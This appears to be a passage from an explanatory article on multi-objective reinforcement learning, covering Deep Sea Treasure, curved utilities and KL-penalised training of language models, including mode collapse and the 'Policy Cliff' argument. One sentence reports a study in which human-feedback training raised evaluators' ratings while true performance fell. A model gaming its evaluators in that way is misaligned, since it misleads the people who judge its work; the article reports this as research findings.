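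| Always the nearest | 1 | 1 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Always the one worth 50 | 50 | 14 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Always the farthest | 124 | 19 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Farthest on 27% of runs, nearest on the rest | 34.2 | 5.9 | 2.36 | 0.13 |

The mixture in the last row is the best policy for the average outcome. For single runs, it is much worse than always taking the treasure worth 50, because most runs end with almost nothing.

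Curvature also affects switching differently under the two criteria. If the cost per step rises from 0.20 to 0.21, the best mixture for the average outcome changes only slightly, and its average treasure falls from 34.2 to 32.5. For single runs, the treasure worth 50 remains best until the cost reaches about 0.228, where the best choice jumps to the treasure worth 16. The best choice can still jump because the average utility of single runs is linear in the probabilities of the outcomes, so some deterministic policy is always optimal. The logarithm makes two intermediate treasures attainable and shortens the jumps.

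Some problems involve both criteria at once. Mertens and colleagues consider an employer who assigns three workers to three jobs with different levels of toxic exposure. A large dose in one day is harmful, and so is a moderate dose every day for a month or for years. They applied a curved utility to daily doses, monthly totals and long-run averages, and trained a separate agent for each.

The agent trained on daily doses mostly kept workers on jobs that matched their skills. The agent trained on monthly totals rotated them so that each received a total close to the limit of 400. The agent trained on long-run averages protected the two more experienced workers and gave the third a high dose. When the researchers combined all three criteria, the agent favoured the same two workers even more strongly.

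These differences may not all come from the criteria. The researchers used a different learning algorithm for each criterion and repeated each experiment only three times. Their utility function gives a worker at the limit a score of 0.5, so three workers at the limit score 1.5 in total. Always giving the most toxic job to the least experienced worker would score about 1.95, even when applied to each month separately. The balanced schedule is fairer, but it does not appear to be the best under the formula the agent was supposed to maximise.

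### Curved utilities and targets in practice

*AETDICE* (2026) notes that linear weights cannot express preferences for fairness, balance or avoiding risk, and that recent work has turned to concave utilities of the totals. As in the two-project budget, choosing better weights cannot fix an objective with the wrong form.

A designer can instead set a target for one objective and maximise the other. If the submarine must finish within a given number of steps, the designer can select any of the ten treasures by choosing the limit. *gTLO* (2022) uses one such method, thresholded lexicographic ordering, and tests it on Deep Sea Treasure with the original type of curve.

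A small change in a target, such as a limit on steps, can also cause a jump. Raising the limit from 13 steps to 14 increases the best treasure from 24 to 50, and raising it from 18 to 19 increases it from 74 to 124. If the limit applies only to the average number of steps, the agent can randomise, and each extra step allowed adds about 6.8 to the average treasure. The designer therefore has to decide where to set the limit and whether it applies to every run or to the average.

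Another option is the Chebyshev function, which compares an outcome with an ideal point. It multiplies the shortfall in each objective by a weight and takes the largest result as the score, which the agent tries to minimize. Suppose the ideal is a treasure of 124 in one step, with weights of 0.15 for treasure and 0.85 for time. The treasure worth 50 is 74 below the ideal value and takes 13 more steps, which gives weighted shortfalls of 11.1 and 11.05. Its score is therefore 11.1, the lowest of the ten treasures. The farthest treasure scores 15.3 and the nearest scores 18.45.

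In *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé proposed this function for reinforcement learning and argued that it can find outcomes on a Pareto front of any shape. But in Shah and Jeewa's tests it found only three treasures, one more than linear weights did. Applying the function exactly to the ten discounted outcomes, with the same 11 weights, would have selected five, so the learning method must account for some of the missing outcomes.

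The likely reason is that ordinary reinforcement learning breaks a long problem into steps. With a linear objective, past and future rewards add up, so the best way to continue from a state does not depend on the rewards already received. It can depend on them when the utility is curved, so a submarine that has used ten steps may need to choose differently from one in the same place that has used five. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) deals with this by giving the agent its accumulated rewards as an extra input, and uses the Chebyshev function to look for intermediate treasures.

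Linear weights did better in Shah and Jeewa's second test, Four-Room, where an agent collects three kinds of objects. With 64 sets of weights for each method, linear weighting found 12 unbeaten outcomes and Chebyshev weighting found 9. The linear outcomes also covered more of the space of possible trade-offs. Nobody knows the true Pareto front for this task, so we can't tell how many outcomes both methods missed.

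Other recent results are mixed too. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) reports that a smoothed version of the Chebyshev function works better than weighted sums on curves that sag inward, but still has trouble when the curve also has gaps.

*Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried several nonlinear ways of combining objectives in PPO, a training algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. All of them made training unstable and reduced performance because they conflicted with how PPO applies this limit. This is a good reason not to put a nonlinear function into unmodified PPO, but it does not show that the nonlinear objectives themselves were wrong.

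Another difficulty with a concave utility of average totals is that noisy estimates bias the learning. The slope of the logarithm at a treasure of T is 1/T. Suppose the true average treasure is 40, but the agent's estimate is equally likely to be 20 or 60. The correct slope is 0.025, but the average of the estimated slopes is 0.033, a third too high. A linear objective avoids this problem because its slope is the same everywhere.

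*Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that policy-gradient methods, which improve a policy by small steps, can overcome this bias. Apart from logarithmic factors, the data they need grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes about four times as much data. The guarantee applies to the utility of the average outcome, so it does not cover someone who needs every run to go well.

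## Language models trained on several near-equal rewards

A language model has far more possible answers to a prompt than the ten treasures in Deep Sea Treasure, and it gives each one a probability. Developers often adjust these probabilities with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, an automatic check or a reward model (a program trained to predict people's ratings) scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Many answers get nearly the same score, so a small change in the reward can change which one is best.

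### Why expected reward favours a single answer

Suppose a prompt has n possible answers with probabilities p₁ to pₙ and rewards r₁ to rₙ. The expected reward, p₁r₁ + … + pₙrₙ, is a linear objective with the rewards as weights and the probabilities as the variables. The feasible set is a polytope with one vertex for each answer, representing a policy that always gives that answer. If one answer has the highest reward, the best policy always gives it. Every pair of vertices is adjacent, so the best policy can switch directly from any answer to any other when the two highest rewards change order.

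When developers add several rewards together, the weights determine the gaps between the answers' total rewards. Suppose answer A scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for harmlessness, while answer B scores 0.5 and 0.9. They tie at equal weights. If the weight on helpfulness rises from 0.5 to 0.501 and the weight on harmlessness falls to 0.499, A leads by 0.0008 and the best policy gives A every time.

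Much training on mathematics and programming gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. All correct answers then tie, and any division of probability among them is optimal. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes how, in practice, training on expected reward alone tends to concentrate a model on a few high-reward answers and suppress others that are just as good, an effect called mode collapse.

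Expected reward does not penalize a loss of variety. Suppose a user asks twice for a cat's name, and the model chooses between two equally good names, giving the first with probability p. The chance of getting two different names is 2p(1 − p), which is 50% for an even split and zero if the model always gives the same name. The expected reward is the same in both cases. A user who wants variety therefore has an objective that is curved in p.

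### The argument in *The Policy Cliff*

In *The Policy Cliff*, Xu (2025) analyses a model that writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1). The value of an action is the total discounted reward from taking it and then choosing optimally.

The optimal values change continuously with the rewards. If no reward changes by more than δ, no optimal value changes by more than δ + γδ + γ²δ + …, which adds up to δ/(1 − γ).

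The chosen action can still jump. Xu's argument has four steps.

1. Take a text after which tokens a and b tie for best, and suppose the policy picks a.
2. Raise the value of b by a small amount ε, without raising the value of any other tied token.
3. Work backwards to the rewards that would produce these values. The reward for a step is the value of the action minus γ times the best value available at the next step, so no reward has to change by more than (1 + γ)ε.
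4. Under the new rewards, b is the only best token, however small ε is. The policy must switch from a to b.

Dividing the probability evenly among tied tokens does not prevent the jump. If m tokens tie and the new reward is higher for one of them, that token's probability rises from 1/m to 1. This moves half of the probability when two tokens tie and 90% when ten do.

Such ties are likely because several words often work equally well in a sentence. But the theorem measures changes in probability, not meaning, so a switch from "big" to "large" counts as much as a switch from refusing a request to accepting it.

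Xu then adds an entropy bonus of strength α. Entropy, −Σ p ln p, is zero when one action has all the probability and highest when all actions are equally likely. With the bonus, the best policy is unique and gives each action a probability proportional to exp(value/α). If no reward changes by more than δ, then

probability that moves ≤ δ / (2α(1 − γ))

With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, a change of 0.001 in the rewards moves at most 10% of the probability. With γ = 0.99, the bound allows the same change to move all of it. We can avoid this weakness by treating a whole answer as a single action. There are then no later steps to discount, so we can set γ to 0, and the bound becomes δ/(2α).

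An entropy bonus can make a language model's output worse because it also rewards spreading probability over bad answers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ different 20-token texts. If α is 0.05 and nonsense scores 1 less than a good answer, each nonsense text gets only two billionths of the good answer's probability, but there are so many of them that together they would get almost all the probability.

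### How a penalty turns the jump into a slope

Developers more often subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model before this stage of training. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), where p and q are the trained model's and the reference model's probabilities for an answer. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows that subtracting this penalty is equivalent to adding an entropy bonus and a term linear in the probabilities p. All the curvature therefore comes from the entropy bonus, while the linear term keeps nonsense unlikely.

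The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to q × exp(r/β), so for two answers A and B,

odds of A over B = (q_A / q_B) × exp((r_A − r_B) / β)

Suppose the reference model assigns A and B equal probability and β is 0.05. If A scores 0.1 less than B, the odds of A against B are exp(−2), so the trained model produces A 12% of the time, compared with 88% if A scores 0.1 more. Without the penalty, A's share would jump from 0% to 100% as the gap passed zero. With the penalty, the share rises continuously but steeply, by about 5 percentage points for each 0.01 of reward near the tie.

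| Penalty strength β | A's share with a lead of 0.01 | A's share with a lead of 0.1 | Change in the gap that takes A from 12% to 88% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 55% | 2 |
| 0.05 | 55% | 88% | 0.2 |
| 0.01 | 73% | 99.995% | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 99.995% | almost 100% | 0.004 |

In the example with helpfulness and harmlessness, if β is 0.05, A's share rises from 12% to 88% as the weight on helpfulness goes from 0.375 to 0.625. If β is 0.001, the same increase occurs between weights of 0.4975 and 0.5025.

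GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) report in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the lowest of these settings is common. They calculate that at this setting a lead of 0.1 makes one answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. The less likely answer then has a probability below 10⁻⁴³, which is effectively zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* includes a proof that a KL penalty prevents collapse, but only in the sense that every answer the reference model can give keeps a non-zero probability.

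When two answers have the same reward, the optimal policy keeps the reference model's odds between them, whatever the penalty weight β. If the reference model prefers A to B by 15 to 1, so does the optimal policy. The penalty breaks the tie by selecting the mixture closest to the reference model.

GX-Chen and colleagues correct this by adjusting the rewards of all answers above a quality threshold, so that rarer ones get slightly more. To make A and B equally likely, B needs an extra reward of β × ln 15, which is 0.135 when β is 0.05 and only 0.0027 when β is 0.001. The correction is smaller at low β because a weakly penalised policy is more sensitive to small differences in reward, which is also why it is fragile.

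Changing β can also change which answer is more likely. In one of the paper's examples, a common answer has a reward of 0.75 and a rarer one has a reward of 1. The two are equally likely at β ≈ 0.132. Counting only these two answers, the rarer one's share rises gradually from 44% at β = 0.15 to 65% at β = 0.10.

The best probabilities also depend on the form of the penalty. Some developers use the forward KL divergence, which swaps the roles of the trained model and the reference model. The best probabilities are then proportional to q/(Λ − r), where Λ is a number slightly above the highest reward, chosen to make the probabilities add up to 1. If two answers start out equally likely, their rewards differ by 0.1, and β = 0.001, the worse answer keeps a probability of 0.5%, compared with less than 10⁻⁴³ under the usual penalty.

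### What the curvature protects

The second-order bound from the two-project budget also applies here, with entropy providing the curvature. If we measure the distance between two policies as the sum of the absolute changes in their probabilities, the penalised objective has curvature of at least β. So if no answer's reward is wrong by more than e, the loss is at most e²/(2β).

Suppose β is 0.05 and A's true reward is 0.01 higher than B's, but the developer has swapped their rewards. The model gives A 45% of the time instead of 55%. The loss is just under the bound of 0.001, compared with 0.01 if there were no penalty. If the true lead is 0.1, the loss from swapping the rewards is 0.076, and the bound is 0.1, the same as the loss without a penalty. With β at 0.001, the bound doesn't help even when the true lead is only 0.01.

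These figures measure loss in the penalised objective, which may differ from what people want. Even with correct rewards, a model with β = 0.05 gives B 12% of the time when A is better by 0.1. The penalty also pulls the trained model towards the reference model's habits, even bad ones. If the reference model gives B 99 times as often as A, the trained model gives A, the better answer, only 7% of the time. As in the two-project budget, the bound offers little protection if the objective leaves out something important.

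### How Xu tested the theory

In the main experiment, Xu trained a version of Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, a language model with 72 billion parameters that also accepts images. The prompts covered safety, human values and general tasks, with a separate reward model for each. The KL penalty coefficient was 0.001.

Models 1 and 2 learned from the same prompts in the same proportions, but with slightly different safety reward models. Model 3 used the same rewards as Model 1, but Xu removed about 200 prompts that human annotators had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal. Xu reports significant differences between Models 1 and 2 on safety and human-values benchmarks that differed from the training data. Models 1 and 3 also performed very differently.

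The results are consistent with a steep response to rewards, but they are weak evidence for a jump. Xu does not say how much the safety rewards changed and mentions no repeat runs, so ordinary variation between training runs could explain part of the difference. Two software frameworks gave comparable final performance, which suggests this variation was limited. Xu would have needed several reward models between the first two to distinguish a jump from a steep slope. The third model tests a change in the prompts rather than the rewards. Xu acknowledges that the theory still lacks systematic empirical tests.

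The paper's other examples of observed behaviour come from studies by other researchers, which Xu reinterprets. Fu and colleagues (2025) trained four Qwen models to solve mathematics problems and found that they got worse at following instructions, such as those about format. In the model with the largest drop, the share of answers that met every instruction fell from 16% to 10.5%, while correctness rose from 13.6% to 28.4%. In the other three models, the share fell by between 0.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Xu attributes the decline to a reward that left out instruction-following. This explanation is plausible, but it does not require the best choice to jump.

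Wen and colleagues (2024) found that training on human feedback raised human evaluators' ratings by 9.4 points while true performance fell by 1.8. This shows the harm a wrong reward can do, but doesn't show the effect of a small change in a reward. Xu also discusses experiments by Liang and colleagues (2025), in which removing one dataset from the training mixture caused large and uneven changes in performance. Xu calls this evidence suggestive because nobody knows how much the removal changed the overall reward.

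Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) reduced the reward by 0.0003 for every token by which a solution missed a requested length. A solution that misses the target by 1,000 tokens therefore loses 0.3, which is not small next to a reward of 1 for a correct answer, although Xu describes this as a small reward that breaks ties between correct solutions. The trained models adjusted the length of their solutions to the request over a range of targets, so this is also an example of controlled, gradual behaviour.

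### Experiments on penalties and reward weights

GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to output either 1 or 2 at random, using several penalty strengths and random seeds. Either number earned a reward of 1 if the format was correct. All but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty produced only one of the numbers by the end of training. With the adjusted rewards, many runs produced both almost equally often and still learned the format.

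The collapse under the ordinary penalty is more extreme than theory predicts for the optimal policy. The two numbers have equal rewards, so the optimal policy would keep the reference model's odds between them. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which the reference model preferred, but the rest settled on the other number, which the optimal policy would not favor.

Training Qwen3-1.7B on ordinary chat prompts and testing it on creative questions produced much milder changes. GRPO and RLOO are common training algorithms that compare each answer with other answers to the same prompt.

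| Training | Variety of word sequences | Diversity of meaning | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| Adjusted rewards, usual KL | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| Adjusted rewards, forward KL | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

Ordinary training increased the variety of wording but reduced the diversity of meaning by about 12%. The number of distinct kinds of answer hardly changed relative to its standard error of about 0.25. Adjusting the rewards produced more kinds of answer but did not restore the lost diversity of meaning. In a separate test on designing drug molecules, the adjustment increased the average number of different high-scoring molecules from 6,569 to 6,834 in one task, but did not consistently improve broader measures of diversity.

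*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) also reports a gradual response. Without a KL penalty, answer diversity fell continuously during training. A penalty preserved some diversity but reduced accuracy on the training tasks. The analysis suggests that this trade is worthwhile when the starting model is already capable, but that a penalty that keeps a model close to a weak starting model can prevent it from learning.

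Even a large change in the weights on different rewards can have too little effect. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training language models to produce formal models of processes, with rewards for several aspects of quality. Weights of 3:1:1 failed to steer a Llama model towards the favoured aspect and only partly steered a Qwen model. Training pushed the outputs towards simplicity even when the weights should have pushed them the other way. In one case, however, a model abruptly went from mostly following the rules for valid outputs to mostly breaking them.

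The training algorithm can also determine how a model responds to reward weights. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) covers models that call software tools in several languages. In its experiments, multiplying the reward by 1.5 or 3 on the tokens most likely to be in the wrong language improved results with GRPO but made PPO training unstable, because PPO normalised the rewards across each batch.

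### Why training may not reach the optimum

The formulas above describe the best possible policy, but training starts from the reference model and stops after a limited number of steps. Models trained on pass-or-fail rewards lose diversity even with a KL penalty in the objective, so *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) studies how the probabilities of two groups of answers change during training.

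One cause is that common answers get more reinforcement. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) describes this as a feedback loop in which an answer's current probability amplifies its total learning signal. Suppose a model gives correct answer A 30% of the time, correct answer B 10% of the time and a wrong answer otherwise. Simple gradient ascent on expected reward, with a separate adjustable score for each answer, at first raises A's score three times as fast as B's. By the time the wrong answer's share has fallen to 1%, A is about 24 times as likely as B, although their rewards are equal. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise traces mode collapse to the objective and argues that too little exploration doesn't fully explain it.

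The effect depends on the training method, and another idealised method, the natural gradient, would leave A three times as likely as B. It changes the logarithm of the odds at a rate equal to the gap in reward, so after training for time t the odds are the reference odds times exp(t × gap). The optimal policy under a KL penalty of strength 1/t has exactly the same odds. Stopping at t = 20 therefore gives the same policy as a penalty of 0.05, so early stopping can make the policy change gradually as the rewards change, even when the objective has no curvature.

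Random sampling adds to the differences between runs. If a model writes groups of eight answers per prompt, a correct answer with a 1% probability is absent from 92% of the groups and gets no direct reinforcement from them. A neural network also cannot set each answer's probability separately, because changing its parameters to favour one answer affects many others. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) cites work by Eysenbach and Levine showing that an entropy bonus may fail to prevent collapse once a policy has become confident in an inferior solution.

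Normalising rewards can make a model more sensitive to small reward gaps than you would expect from the KL penalty alone. GRPO usually subtracts the average reward of a group of answers from each reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation. If half the answers score 0.501 and half score 0.500, their normalised rewards are +1 and −1, just as they would be if the scores were 1 and 0. The gap of 0.001 affects training as strongly as a gap of 1, while the KL penalty stays the same size. Xu's experiment normalised rewards within groups of eight answers, which may have contributed to the large differences between models.

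Limits on the size of each update also affect diversity. PPO and GRPO clip updates using two settings, one that limits increases in a token's probability and one that limits decreases. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that these settings changed the entropy of a small Qwen model even when the rewards were random. With random rewards, no answer earns a higher reward than another on average, so the change in diversity must have come from the training method.
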